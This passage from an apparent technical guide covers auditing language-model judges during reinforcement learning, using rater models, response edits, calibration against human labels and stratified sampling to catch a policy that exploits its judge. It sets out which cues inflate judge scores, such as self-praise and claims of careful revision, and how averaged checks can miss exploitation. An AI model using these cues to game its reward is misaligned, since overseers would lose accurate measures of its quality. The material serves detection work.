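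Jiao and colleagues report that many researchers accept values from 0.5 to 1.5, stricter ones use 0.7 to 1.3, and some suggest 0.8 to 1.2 for scores that decide something important. A high value means that the judge is erratic or responds to something the other judges ignore. A low value means that its scores vary less than expected, as when a rater keeps to the middle grades. In their study, three language models had values between 1.36 and 1.41, and the two human raters had the lowest, around 0.6. Jiao and colleagues suggest that the human raters may have preferred middle grades. The low values could also mean that their scores followed the pooled ranking closely, which can happen whether or not that ranking is right.

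Researchers in the Rasch tradition treat misfit as information about the judge or the rubric, not as a reason to make the model more flexible. This approach is seriously limited for an audit because growing leniency can cause almost no misfit. In the invented run, if the auditor leaves out the judge-by-checkpoint term, the training judge's growing leniency raises its infit from 1 to only about 1.01. A steady shift of half a logit changes most predicted probabilities by around 0.1, which is tiny compared with the ordinary randomness of a yes-or-no verdict. Good fit is therefore no evidence against exploitation, and the auditor has to estimate the judge-by-checkpoint term.

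The auditor learns more from residuals by averaging them without squaring, because errors in the same direction then add up. If the training judge's residuals average +0.15 on step-400 responses that contain self-praise and zero on the other step-400 responses, self-praise is a good candidate for the edited-response tests in the next section.

### Four judges do not supply four times the evidence

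The standard model treats every verdict as separate evidence about the response. With ten criteria, each having a 50% chance of credit, one judge's verdicts give the response's quality a standard error of 0.63 logits. Adding three judges lowers this to 0.32, and a hundred judges would lower it to 0.06. But the response still meets or fails the same ten criteria. If it happened to meet nine where a typical response of its quality meets five, all hundred judges would credit the same nine and agree on an estimate that is too high.

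Patz, Junker and colleagues (2002), in *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items*, trace the mistake to a missing layer. The standard model goes straight from the pupil's ability to the raters' scores and leaves out the piece of work that the raters all read. Earlier simulations that they cite found that with only two raters per answer, the reported standard errors were already well below those of a model without raters. The hierarchical rater model restores the layer in two stages:

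1. Quality and difficulty determine an ideal rating for each criterion on each response, which is what a perfectly consistent judge without bias would give.
2. Each judge reports a rating that may differ from the ideal one, with probabilities that belong to that judge.

However many judges the auditor adds, the standard error of quality cannot fall below what one perfect judge would give, here 0.63.

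The second stage also describes exploitation more concretely than logits do. Suppose the panel's averages are accurate, so responses meet 50% of the criteria at step 0 and 56% at step 400, and the training judge always misses 10% of the criteria they meet.

| Ideal verdict | Training judge credits at step 0 | Training judge credits at step 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Met | 90% | 90% |
| Unmet | 10% | 45% |

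The judge has to credit 45% of the unmet criteria to give an average of 0.70 at step 400, because 0.90 × 0.56 + 0.45 × 0.44 is about 0.70. If a judge's error rates stay the same, its probabilities of crediting met and unmet criteria are the same at every checkpoint, so the false quarter-logit change in the earlier example does not arise.

The model assumes that judges err independently once the ideal rating is known. Kohli showed with a panel of nine that language-model judges do not. When most of them make the same mistake, the model's estimate of the ideal rating reflects that mistake. Patz and colleagues themselves describe the estimated ideal rating as a kind of consensus. Their model corrects the margin of error but does not remove errors that the judges share.

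Dependence between the judges matters less for the extra leniency, which is estimated from differences between judges on the same responses. Anything unusual about a response affects all the judges, so it largely cancels. The danger for this estimate is halo, which makes a judge's own verdicts on a response depend on one another. Resampling whole prompts and refitting the model each time accounts for both kinds of dependence.

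### Results from language-model judges

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) is the most thorough test of these interaction terms on language models. Nine models answered ten questions about the hatefulness of social media comments, from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. The study fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at values estimated from 11,143 human raters, so only the models' severity and thresholds could vary. Here, a severe rater means one who is slow to call a comment hateful. All nine models were less severe than the median person, by between 0.18 logits (GPT-5.4) and 1.27 logits (Llama 3.3 70B). But Sunkavalli's essay judges were mostly harsher than people, so whether models are harsher or more lenient than people evidently depends on the task.

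Sachdeva and Boudol then added two kinds of interaction.

| Interaction | Comments | Terms | Significant terms | Joint test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model by question | 70 | 90 | 30 | χ² = 500 on 90 degrees of freedom |
| Model by group targeted | 5,990 | 126 | 82 | χ² = 2,723 on 135 degrees of freedom |

Without interactions, the χ² statistic would be close to its degrees of freedom, so both results rule out a single severity for each model. The models called comments hate speech more readily than their general severity predicts, but called them dehumanising, violent or genocidal less readily. All nine rated comments about Muslims as hateful more readily than otherwise comparable comments, and most did so less readily for comments about gay people. The number of significant terms probably overstates how common such effects are, because the second analysis used far more comments, which makes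 small effects significant, and both analyses treated the human scores as exact.

The group a comment targets in this design corresponds to the checkpoint in a training audit. The terms show that the models rate comments about Muslims differently than people do, but they cannot show whether the models or the people are biased, because the human ratings define the scale. The same limit applies when interpreting a training audit.

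The researchers also reversed the order of the questions and fitted each model's two sets of answers as though they came from two raters. The reversal made four models significantly more severe, and it nearly halved the odds that GPT-OSS 120B would choose the next more hateful answer. Changing only the prompt thus shifted that model's severity by 0.61 logits, as large a shift as the one in the invented run. An auditor can likewise treat the training judge at steps 0 and 400 as two raters.

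When Sachdeva and Boudol estimated the scale from the nine models' answers without the human values, the comments came out in much the same order as on the human scale (a correlation of 0.92). But the most extreme questions were much further apart, and the thresholds for dehumanisation, violence and genocide were out of order. The models still agreed well with one another about violence, which shows that judges can agree closely while using a scale's grades in a way that makes little sense.

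In Jiao and colleagues' study, a single severity estimate also hid large differences between criteria. DeepSeek V3 was lenient on task completion (−0.30) and harsh on language use (0.54). A policy could therefore make this judge look more lenient by shifting its strengths from one kind of criterion to another. With only 30 students and four writing tasks, the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference of 0.84 is large compared with the standard errors of 0.11.

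Much of the disagreement between judges and people remains after correcting for severity. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* fitted the many-facet model separately to ratings from 17 open-weight judges and from eight people, who had all rated 1,600 news summaries on four qualities. The two sets of quality estimates correlated at 0.37. The usual measure of reliability was high for both groups, at 0.95 for the judges and 0.86 for the people. If both groups had measured the same thing with that precision, the correlation would have been about 0.90. Either they measured partly different things or, as Patz and colleagues' argument suggests, the model made both groups look more precise than they were.

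The study focused mainly on residual hardness, the average size of the residuals for one summary on one quality. This shows where raters remain unpredictable after the model accounts for severity and difficulty. Hardness for the judges and hardness for people had a rank correlation of only 0.09. The judges were least predictable on factual consistency with the article, where 75% of cases counted as hard for them and 51% for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% for the judges and 57% for people. Restricting the comparison to the larger judges and the three expert raters raised the correlation for quality to 0.69 but left the correlation for hardness at 0.09. An average over three people's residuals is noisy, which lowers any correlation, so the true overlap is probably greater. Still, an auditor who gives people only the cases on which the AI judges disagree would miss many that people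 find hard.

None of the judges in these three studies had a policy trained against it. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish's data come closer to that situation, because four of the 19 sources of summaries were policies that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning on a reward model of human preferences. Fifteen people rated the summaries, and their severity varied from source to source, though the samples were often small. After adjustment for the raters, two of the four policies moved ahead of all the other sources, including the summaries written by people. This ranking is tentative, since the paper names no anchor that would make the 19 separately fitted scales comparable. The reward model was not one of the raters, so the data cannot show whether it had become more lenient towards the policies trained on its scores.

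## Testing suspected features by editing responses

Differential item functioning and rater models can show that the training judge scores late responses more generously than early ones, but not what in the responses causes this. The judge may overrate a habit such as self-praise, or the policy may now do something that the criterion rightly rewards. ETS faced a similar problem when e-rater, its essay-scoring program, scored essays from mainland China more than half a standard deviation higher than human raters did, but showed no such difference for essays from Taiwan. ETS needed a separate study to suggest causes, including that e-rater penalized grammatical errors too lightly and gave too much credit for length.

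An auditor can test whether a feature affects the judge's scores by adding or removing it, keeping the content the same, and having the judge score both versions. Meng, Karumbaiah and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Biases in Large Language Model Assessment of Linguistically Diverse Texts*, recommend this because comparisons between groups of writers mix bias with real differences in ability, whereas an edit isolates the feature.

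### Choosing what to edit

The auditor first collects responses that the judge scored highly at step 0 and at step 400, using the same prompts for both, and lists the features found only in the step-400 responses. Comparing only high-scoring responses keeps ordinary differences between good and bad responses off the list.

A program can count some candidate features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text, and measures the share of a response's words that also appear in the prompt. Self-praise and stock phrases need a list of wordings or a model to label them. The list of candidates should also include patterns found before training. The auditor should pick candidates using half the prompts and measure them on the other half, because a feature that stood out by chance in the first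 half will look more common there than it is.

### Making the edit and checking it

1. Pick about 100 late responses that contain the feature, at random and without regard to score, and remove it. Add it to some responses that lack it.
2. Have people who don't know the purpose of the test check that both versions make the same claims and leave out the same things.
3. Have the training judge and the panel score both versions afresh.

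The unedited version needs a fresh score, as drift anchors do, because responses chosen for their high scores tend to score lower the second time, even without an edit. Meng and colleagues saw the reverse in the school essays that GPT-4o had scored lowest, which scored higher on average the second time, before any editing.

Deleting a fixed closing sentence leaves the rest of a response untouched, but changing the tone requires rewriting the response. Another language model usually does this, and it may also tidy the grammar or drop a detail. *RATE* (2024), a method for measuring which attributes a reward model rewards, checks for this by rewriting each response a second time to restore the original attribute. Suppose that responses from late in training average 0.72 with self-praise, 0.54 after a model removes the praise, and 0.69 after the model puts it back. Rewriting alone lowered the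 average by 0.03. The fairer estimate of the effect of self-praise is 0.69 − 0.54, or 0.15, because the model rewrote both of those versions.

For a harder test, the auditor can move the feature from a better response to a worse one. A sound judge should still prefer the better response. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) uses this test on pairs of responses.

Length is the most awkward feature to edit because shortening a response can remove content that earned credit. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), criteria that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the rubric weight in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, and longer responses to the same prompt met more of them. Some of the extra credit for length is therefore deserved. It is safer to lengthen a response with text that adds nothing, such as a restatement of the question.

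### How much of the rise a feature explains

Once the auditor knows what a feature is worth to the judge, its share of the rise is

contribution = effect on the score × growth in prevalence

In the invented run, self-praise adds 0.15 to a response's score from the judge, and the share of responses containing it grows from 10% to 70%. It therefore accounts for 0.15 × 0.60, or 0.09, of the 0.20 rise. Suppose the same edits show that self-praise adds 0.05 to the panel's score.

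| Score | Rise | Contribution of self-praise | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Panel | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Gap | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

A response is no more useful for praising itself, so the 0.03 that the panel adds for self-praise is also an error, and only half of the confirmed improvement is left. The gap alone could not have revealed this error, because the judge and the panel share it. Headings are harder to assess. If the panel also adds 0.05 for headings, they may help readers, and the auditor needs human raters to find out.

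If the effects measured on 100 edited responses have a standard deviation of 0.20, and the auditor counts self-praise in 300 responses per checkpoint, the 95% interval for self-praise's contribution runs from about 0.065 to 0.115. Most of that uncertainty comes from the edits, so editing more responses narrows the interval faster than counting self-praise in more responses.

The simple product assumes that the feature is worth the same at both checkpoints. If it isn't, the auditor has to edit responses from both and calculate

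contribution = late prevalence × late effect − early prevalence × early effect

If the early effect is 0.05, the contribution of self-praise becomes 0.70 × 0.15 − 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.10. Both formulas also assume that the judge has not changed, that the edit changes nothing else, and that the feature's effect does not depend on other features.

Even when all of this holds, the 0.09 describes the finished policy and doesn't predict what a repair would achieve. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting one bias redirects training towards other biases, and names sycophancy and expressed confidence as the most likely to be linked to length.

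### What edits have revealed about AI judges

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, tested twelve biases in six judges: ChatGPT, GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o, GLM-4, Claude 3.5 and Qwen2-72B. For nine of the biases, they had a judge choose the better of two answers, changed an answer or how it was presented, and had the judge choose again. They also repeated the comparison with nothing changed, to measure how often a judge's choice changes anyway.

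| What changed | Same verdict after the change | Same verdict with no change |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer with no new information | 88–98% | 97–100% |
| Emotional wording | 65–80% | 97–100% |
| Faulty reasoning | 92–99% | 97–100% |
| Order of the answers | 57–83% | 86–93% |
| Names of the models that wrote them | 84–88% | 86–93% |
| Claim that most people prefer one answer | 61–79% | 86–93% |
| Irrelevant detail | 71–88% | 86–93% |
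| Fake citation | 66–87% | 86–93% |
| Author's social identity | 68–91% | 86–93% |

The last column shows how often each judge repeated its verdict when nothing had changed, which is the baseline for the other columns. GPT-4-Turbo kept 84.6% of its verdicts after a fake citation was added, close to its baseline of 85.6%, so this result is little evidence of a serious weakness. ChatGPT kept only 66.2%, compared with a baseline of 90.6%, so the citations clearly affected it.

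The remaining three biases concern reasoning before the verdict (which raised accuracy by 1% to 7%), being shown that an answer had been refined (which changed scores by −5% to +2%), and judging one's own answers. To measure the third, Ye and colleagues compared a judge's score for its own answer with other judges' scores for the same answer. GPT-4-Turbo scored its own answers 9% higher than the other judges did, and ChatGPT scored its own 17% lower. This measure doesn't subtract a judge's general severity. ChatGPT was also by far the harshest scorer in the refinement test, so it may have scored its own answers low because it scores most answers low.

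A policy can exploit only some of these biases. It doesn't control the order of the answers or the judge's instructions. Ye and colleagues put the claims about majority opinion and the author's identity in those instructions, but a policy could write similar claims into its response. The percentages also don't show whether a feature helps or hurts a response. Emotional wording changed many verdicts, but mostly against the response that used it, so a policy would gain by avoiding it.

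### Which cues raise a score

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) also measured direction. They added seven kinds of favourable or unfavourable cues to answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks. The judges, which scored each answer from 1 to 10, were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 14B, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek-V3. Four kinds of cue left the answer itself unchanged. Two others involved rewriting its prose, and human raters found that these rewrites preserved the answer's quality.

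Averaged over the nine benchmarks, the favourable cues changed Llama 3.1 8B's scores as follows.

| Favourable cue | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Statement that the response has been carefully revised | +0.78 |
| A few neutral, scholarly terms | +0.17 |
| A few extra explanatory phrases | +0.16 |
| Plausible academic citation | +0.02 |
| Credit to a strong model, such as "GPT-4:" | +0.01 |
| Author from a well-regarded social group | −0.19 |
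| Note that most reviewers found the response helpful | −0.46 |

The claim of careful revision resembles the self-praise in the invented run, and it would raise the score by about 0.09 on a scale of 0 to 1. On the original scale, its effect ranged from 0.41 on school mathematics to 1.15 on graduate-level science questions, so an auditor has to measure a feature's effect on the prompts used in training. The note about reviewers lowered scores, which a list of known judge biases would not have predicted.

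Unfavourable cues had larger effects, lowering scores on average by 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) to 0.94 (Qwen3 14B), while the favourable cues that did not backfire raised them by 0.02 to 0.24. A policy can therefore gain by dropping habits that the judge dislikes, which an auditor who looks only for new features will miss. Multiplying a feature's effect by its change in frequency captures this gain too. If a hedging phrase lowers the score by 0.10 and falls from 40% to 10% of responses, it contributes −0.10 × −0.30, or 0.03, to the rise.

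None of these experiments involved training a policy against the judges, so they show only which features could raise a policy's reward. Identifying the features a policy adopted requires measuring which ones became more common during its training run.

### Reading bias from the judge's activations

Xu and colleagues also studied the activations of three of the judges, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of a language model produces as it reads a text. The researchers recorded them for the same answer with and without a cue and calculated the difference. For each kind of bias, the differences lay mostly along a few directions, about three to five in one of Llama's late layers.

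They then changed the activations directly. Adding an unfavourable cue's direction while the judge read a clean answer lowered the answer's score, as if the cue had been there. Subtracting the direction while the judge read an answer with the cue brought the score back close to normal. Random changes of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect, which is good evidence that these directions influence the score rather than merely correlate with it.

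The activations also helped predict which answers with an unfavourable cue would lose at least one point. On three benchmarks that the predictor had not seen, its AUROC was 0.82, compared with 0.63 for a language model that read only the text. However, this prediction doesn't suit an audit of training, because it identifies answers that the judge will score too low, while a policy that exploits the judge produces answers that it scores too high. The method also requires access to the judge's weights and training examples of each bias, so for now it can supplement edits but not replace them.

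### How people gamed essay-scoring programs

Testing companies worried about exploitation long before language models could judge essays. In Powers, Burstein and colleagues' *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), 27 people, including students, linguists and writing specialists, read a description of how the automated scorer e-rater worked and wrote essays meant to trick it. Two trained readers also scored the 63 essays. According to a later ETS summary, the writers were right about 26 of the 30 essays they expected to score too high, but only 10 of the 24 they expected to score too low.

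Repeating the same paragraphs several times, or repeating one with small changes, worked best. Other writers rambled or argued badly while using relevant vocabulary and complex sentences. On these essays, e-rater's scores correlated with each reader's at about 0.4, while the readers' scores correlated with each other at 0.82. These writers had a description of the program but got no scores to learn from as they wrote. The policy in the invented run gets 102,400 scores, though no description of its judge.

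Specialists came to call such tricks "construct-irrelevant response strategies", the term in the title of Bejar, Flor and colleagues' 2014 study of automated scoring. Higgins and Heilman proposed measuring how susceptible a scoring program is to them in *Managing What We Can Measure* (2014). They simulated strategies such as repeating an answer or adding words from the question and general academic words. An ETS patent, *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines to Gaming Behavior* (2019), describes the same basic procedure of scoring a set of responses, transforming them and scoring them again.

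Tricks that raise scores on older automated scorers don't necessarily work on newer ones. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) edited 545 answers to a test of personal and professional skills and rescored them with a system built on GPT-5-series models.

| Text added to the answer | Mean score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| A second copy of the answer | 2.82 |
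| A sentence naming the skill being tested | 3.09 |
| A restatement of the scenario | 3.12 |
| A stock sentence promising a respectful approach | 3.28 |

An earlier program reportedly raised scores by 0.93 points on a six-point scale when an answer appeared twice. The newer system lowered scores for duplicated answers, and adding a restatement that made answers 77% longer did not affect its scores. Adding a stock sentence promising to be respectful did raise them slightly, though such a promise is arguably relevant to the skills tested.

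ETS's repairs to e-rater each dealt with a trick that somebody had already found. After the repeated paragraphs, ETS had later versions of e-rater send such essays to human raters. A later program, the BABEL Generator, writes incoherent essays full of the features that scoring programs count. Perelman writes in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that ETS researchers afterwards reported a flag for those essays too.

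### Features that work only together

Editing one feature at a time can mislead when features reinforce each other. Suppose the judge scores four versions of the same responses.

| | No headings | Headings |
|---|---|---|
| No self-praise | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Self-praise | 0.52 | 0.65 |

Adding either feature alone to a plain response raises the score by 0.02, so an auditor who tests them separately on early responses would dismiss both. Removing either from a response that has both lowers the score by 0.13, and summing the two drops gives 0.26, which overstates the features' combined effect of 0.15. Testing the response with neither feature, each feature alone, and both avoids these mistakes. To get a separate figure for each feature, the auditor can average its effects when added first and when added second, which gives 0.075 each and the correct total of 0.15.

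The number of versions doubles with each feature, reaching 32 for five, so a full test is practical only for the few features that grew most. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) notes that researchers still don't know how far a judge's biases add up when several act together.

### Quirks that nobody has named

After accounting for self-praise, 0.08 of the gap in the invented run remains unexplained. Feuer and colleagues suggest a way to measure a bias without identifying it. They had a language model write close variants of each response and measured how much the judge's scores changed. They also measured how much the scores changed when the judge scored the same text again. Their four judges, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-Turbo, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B, were generally fairly sensitive to formatting.

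An auditor could extend this method to training by having a model rewrite responses from late in training in the style of the step-0 responses, while keeping every claim. If the gap falls from 0.14 to 0.04, style, including any quirks nobody has noticed, accounts for about 0.10 of it. The rewriting model may add quirks of its own, so the auditor should also have it rewrite the step-0 responses in their own style and check that their scores stay the same.

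Such rewriting would leave errors about content in place, and the wrong credit that Mahmoud and colleagues classified consisted of these errors. To test for them, the auditor makes an edit that should change the verdict. For example, if a criterion requires three symptoms, the auditor deletes one symptom from responses that name all three. An accurate judge would withdraw the credit every time. If the training judge withdraws it from 80% of early responses but only 50% of late ones, something in the late responses makes the judge miss the omission more often, and the auditor can return to single edits to identify it.

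## Testing the judge against human labels for each checkpoint

Most of the checks so far compare one model's scores with another's, and even the edits rely on models for scoring. An auditor can connect these scores to human opinion by having people score a sample of responses and estimating the human score that each judge score predicts, which is called calibration. A calibration learned from the starting policy's responses may be wrong for later checkpoints, so each of them needs some new human labels.

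### What a judge score predicts

In the invented run, people score all 300 step-0 responses using the same rubrics as the judge. The auditor groups the responses by the training judge's score and averages the human scores in each group. The last column comes from labels people add at step 400.

| Training judge's score | Average human score at step 0 | Responses at step 0 | Responses at step 400 | Average human score at step 400 |
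|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.2 | 0.26 | 90 | 20 | 0.26 |
| About 0.5 | 0.50 | 120 | 60 | 0.50 |
| About 0.8 | 0.74 | 90 | 220 | 0.62 |

At step 0, responses that the judge scored near 0.8 had an average human score of 0.74. If the relation between judge and human scores still holds at step 400, the human average should be (20 × 0.26 + 60 × 0.50 + 220 × 0.74)/300, or 0.66. The judge's average at step 400 is 0.70, so calibration has already removed part of the judge's error.

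*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) replaces the groups with isotonic regression, which fits the best curve that never falls as the judge's score rises. It also recommends adding response length as a second input, because judges often give long responses higher scores regardless of quality. In the paper's experiments, adding length raised the share of policy pairs ranked in the right order from 91.8% to 94.4%.

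The calibration curve gives little information about scores that the starting policy never received. Isotonic regression goes flat above the highest labelled score, where a trained policy will often score. Landesberg and Narayan treat more than 5% of responses outside the labelled range as a warning sign. A new version of the judge also needs a new calibration.

### Why the same prompts are not enough

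The judge's calibration can fail even though the 300 prompts are identical at every checkpoint, because the policy changes how it answers them. At step 0, an answer the judge scored 0.8 was usually good. By step 400, many answers with that score were mediocre and contained self-praise, and people gave all the answers with that score an average of 0.62.

The judge's scores alone can't show whether it still agrees with human labels at a new checkpoint. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that without further assumptions, no method that combines old labels with new unlabelled responses can guarantee a correct calibration. Their proof uses two cases with the same new scores but different human verdicts, and any method is off by at least 0.25 in one of them.

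They also tested 13 judges on eight kinds of task, mostly using fixed rules to decide correctness. Calibrations carried over from another task did harm in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for a simpler calibration fitted to 16 labels from the new task. They changed the task and did not train a policy against the judges, but their proof applies equally to a new checkpoint.

### The transport test

Landesberg and Narayan's transport test checks whether a calibration carries over to a new policy. People label a random sample of the new policy's responses, and the auditor calculates a residual for each one:

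residual = human score − predicted human score

The mean residual over all the policy's responses equals the error in its predicted mean. The test therefore checks whether the sample's mean residual differs from zero by more than chance would explain.

Suppose people label 100 of the step-400 responses. The predictions for these average 0.66 and the human scores average 0.57, so the mean residual is −0.09. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.30, then

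standard error = 0.30/√100 = 0.03

t = −0.09/0.03 = −3

A gap this large would arise by chance about three times in a thousand, so the calibration fails. Landesberg and Narayan advise either recalibrating with labels from the new policy or no longer reporting absolute scores for it. Adding the mean residual to the predicted average gives a corrected estimate of 0.57, but predictions for individual responses may still be wrong.

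The same labels are weaker evidence about whether the policy improved. The human average rose from 0.50 to 0.57, but the 95% interval for that 0.07 rise runs from about 0 to 0.14. That interval includes both the panel's estimate of 0.06 and the 0.03 left after subtracting the panel's credit for self-praise.

### How many labels to collect

For an 80% chance of detecting a given shift at the 5% level, the auditor needs about (2.8 × standard deviation / shift)² labels, the same formula as for drift anchors. With a standard deviation of 0.30, the numbers are:

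| Shift to detect | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 71 |
| 0.05 | 283 |
| 0.02 | 1,764 |

At the 42 cents per response that Contreras paid online raters, 283 labels would cost about $119. Specialists would cost far more.

Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 labels per policy. The test has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.12 with 50 labels, or 0.06 with 200. A checkpoint that passes with so few labels may still have a substantial problem, so the auditor should report the interval for the mean residual along with the verdict. For example, a checkpoint with 100 labels and a mean residual of −0.03 passes the test, but the interval runs from −0.09 to +0.03.

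Labeling 200 responses once each is usually better than labeling 100 responses twice each. Suppose the residuals have a variance of 0.09, with 0.05 from differences between responses and 0.04 from disagreement among raters. The standard error is then 0.021 with 200 responses and 0.026 with 100.

### When to add the calibration's own uncertainty

The standard error of 0.03 treats the calibration as exact. That is appropriate if the auditor only wants to know whether this particular fitted curve is wrong for step 400. But the curve came from a limited number of labels, so it might have been wrong from the start. To claim that training changed the relation between judge and human scores, the auditor has to add the uncertainty in the curve:

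total variance = variance of the mean residual + variance from the calibration

Predictions for step 400 depend mostly on the group with scores near 0.8, which had only 90 of the 300 labels at step 0. If the residuals had the same spread at step 0, calibration contributes a standard error of 0.024, which raises the total standard error to 0.038 and changes t to −2.3. With 100 labels at step 0 instead of 300, t would be −1.8, and the change would no longer be significant.

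The auditor can resample whole prompts, refit the calibration each time and recalculate the mean residual. The extra term is negligible only when the calibration uses many more labels than the new sample, including many at the scores the later policy receives.

### Evidence from the Arena benchmark

Landesberg and Narayan tested their method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Five policies answered every prompt: Llama 3.3 70B, the same model with a different random seed, the same model with different instructions, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a policy designed to be confusing and unhelpful. GPT-4.1-nano was the judge. GPT-5, which costs about 16 times as much, supplied the scores that stood in for human labels.

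The calibration learned on the first policy passed the transport test for three of the others. It failed for the unhelpful policy, with a mean residual of −0.31, so the calibrated judge overrated that policy by almost a third of the scale. The judge still ranked it last, which shows that a judge can rank a policy correctly even when the score it gives is far off.

The benchmark also tested whether 95% confidence intervals contained the true average 95% of the time, as they should, leaving out the unhelpful policy. Intervals calculated from the raw judge scores contained it in none of 50 repetitions, because collecting more scores narrows the interval without removing the judge's bias. Intervals that used the calibration but ignored its uncertainty contained the true average 15% to 52% of the time. Refitting the calibration in each resample and correcting for the average residual raised this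 to about 95%.

These results are good evidence that the statistics work but weaker evidence that the audit works on a trained policy. The stand-in for human labels was another language model from the same company as the judge, so the two may share errors. No policy was trained against the judge. The one policy that failed was also an easy case. If residuals are as spread out as those in the invented run, eight labels would usually reveal a shift of 0.31. The formula gives the test's power against the smaller shifts that a policy might learn in training, but the benchmark didn't check that power.

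### Real improvement can hide exploitation

A calibration can also fail because the policy has improved. In the earlier example, the judge credits 90% of the met criteria and 20% of the unmet ones. When half the criteria are met, 82% of those it credits are met, as are 11% of those it rejects. If the policy improves until 70% are met and the judge's error rates stay the same, the judge credits 69% of the criteria, and the old calibration predicts that 60% are met. The mean residual is +0.10, even though the judge has not changed and the policy has not exploited it.

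Exploitation pushes the residual in the opposite direction, so the two can cancel. In this example, the mean residual would be zero if the judge's rate of crediting unmet criteria had risen from 20% to 68%. The effect has the same direction for scores that combine many criteria, but it is smaller because those scores are less noisy. The −0.09 in the invented run may therefore understate the exploitation.

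The remedy is to have people mark each criterion as met or unmet, then calculate the judge's error rates separately for each checkpoint. If the judge credited 20% of unmet criteria at step 0 and credits 45% at step 400, it has become more likely to give undeserved credit, regardless of the mean residual.

An older correction estimates quality from the judge's error rates instead of a calibration curve. Landesberg and Narayan found that it stayed nearly unbiased when the mix of good and bad cases changed, while their own method was off by up to 0.14. But when the mix stayed the same, the older correction's intervals were nine times as wide as those of their method. The older correction also assumes that the error rates stay fixed, but exploitation changes them, so it too needs new labels at each checkpoint.

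### Errors that cancel and errors at the top

Even without any improvement, positive and negative errors can cancel in the mean residual, as they can in the gap between judge and panel. Afrin and Shihab prove that the mean residual is only a lower bound on the average calibration error. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the residuals separately in ten bands of judge score.

The highest band matters most for training. In the theoretical model of Zhang and colleagues, a response's influence on the trained policy grows exponentially with its rank on the judge's scale. When the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point is moderate (0.25 in their notation), the top tenth of responses has 34% of the influence. They calculate that a scorer that ranks the top 10% correctly can produce a nearly optimal policy at moderate distances from the starting point, even if it is wrong about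 all the rest. Conversely, a small average error may hide an error at the top that training will amplify.

An auditor can prepare for this by dividing the responses into groups and choosing how many to label in each, which is called stratified sampling. Suppose the auditor splits the 100 labels at step 400 evenly between the 60 responses with the highest judge scores and the other 240.

| Stratum | Share of responses | Labels | Mean residual |
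|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth by judge score | 20% | 50 | −0.15 |
| The rest | 80% | 50 | −0.075 |

The overall mean has to weight each stratum by its share of responses: 0.20 × (−0.15) + 0.80 × (−0.075) = −0.09. A plain average of the 100 residuals would give −0.11. Compared with a simple random sample, this design raises the standard error of the overall mean from 0.030 to 0.035 but lowers the standard error for the top fifth from about 0.067 to 0.042.

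If only the overall average matters, the most efficient plan is Neyman allocation, which assigns labels to each stratum in proportion to its share of responses multiplied by its standard deviation. These standard deviations are unknown before labels are collected, so *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) estimates them from the judge's scores. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) assigns fewer labels where the judge predicts human ratings well. Both methods are risky if the auditor estimates the judge's reliability from step 0, since the policy may have learned to exploit the judge where the judge used to be accurate. I would keep a minimum number of labels in every stratum.

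Strata can also be based on topic. Li simulated a product whose quality fell on only one topic, and the cheap judge missed the drop. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, even when a stronger judge checked 30% of the responses, but separate monitors for each topic did.

### Testing several checkpoints

The invented audit has five checkpoints after step 0. Dividing the 5% significance level among them, as with the types of criteria, means testing each at 1%. Detecting a shift of 0.05 then takes 421 labels per checkpoint instead of 283, which is more than the 300 prompts available. Landesberg and Narayan corrected their four tests in the same way, testing each at 1.25%.

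The auditor can instead fix the order of the tests in advance and work backwards from the final checkpoint. The auditor tests step 400 at the full 5% level, tests step 320 only if step 400 fails, and continues back until a checkpoint passes. This keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5% without a correction and saves labels when the final checkpoint is sound. However, it would miss a problem that appeared in the middle of training and disappeared before the end. If the auditor tests each stratum separately, the plan has to include those tests too.

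If auditors collect labels in batches and stop as soon as an ordinary t-test is significant, they raise the false-alarm rate, just as repeated drift checks do. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) offers intervals that remain valid whenever the labelling stops. The method combines the scores of several cheap judges with human labels on randomly selected responses, and the chance of selection can depend on what the auditor has already seen.

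### Noise and habits in human labels

People often label the same response differently. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each response, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of them. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), which studied whether models abandon correct positions under pressure, measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On 30 responses, kappa was 0.395 between two people and between 0.405 and 0.469 for the AI judge with people.

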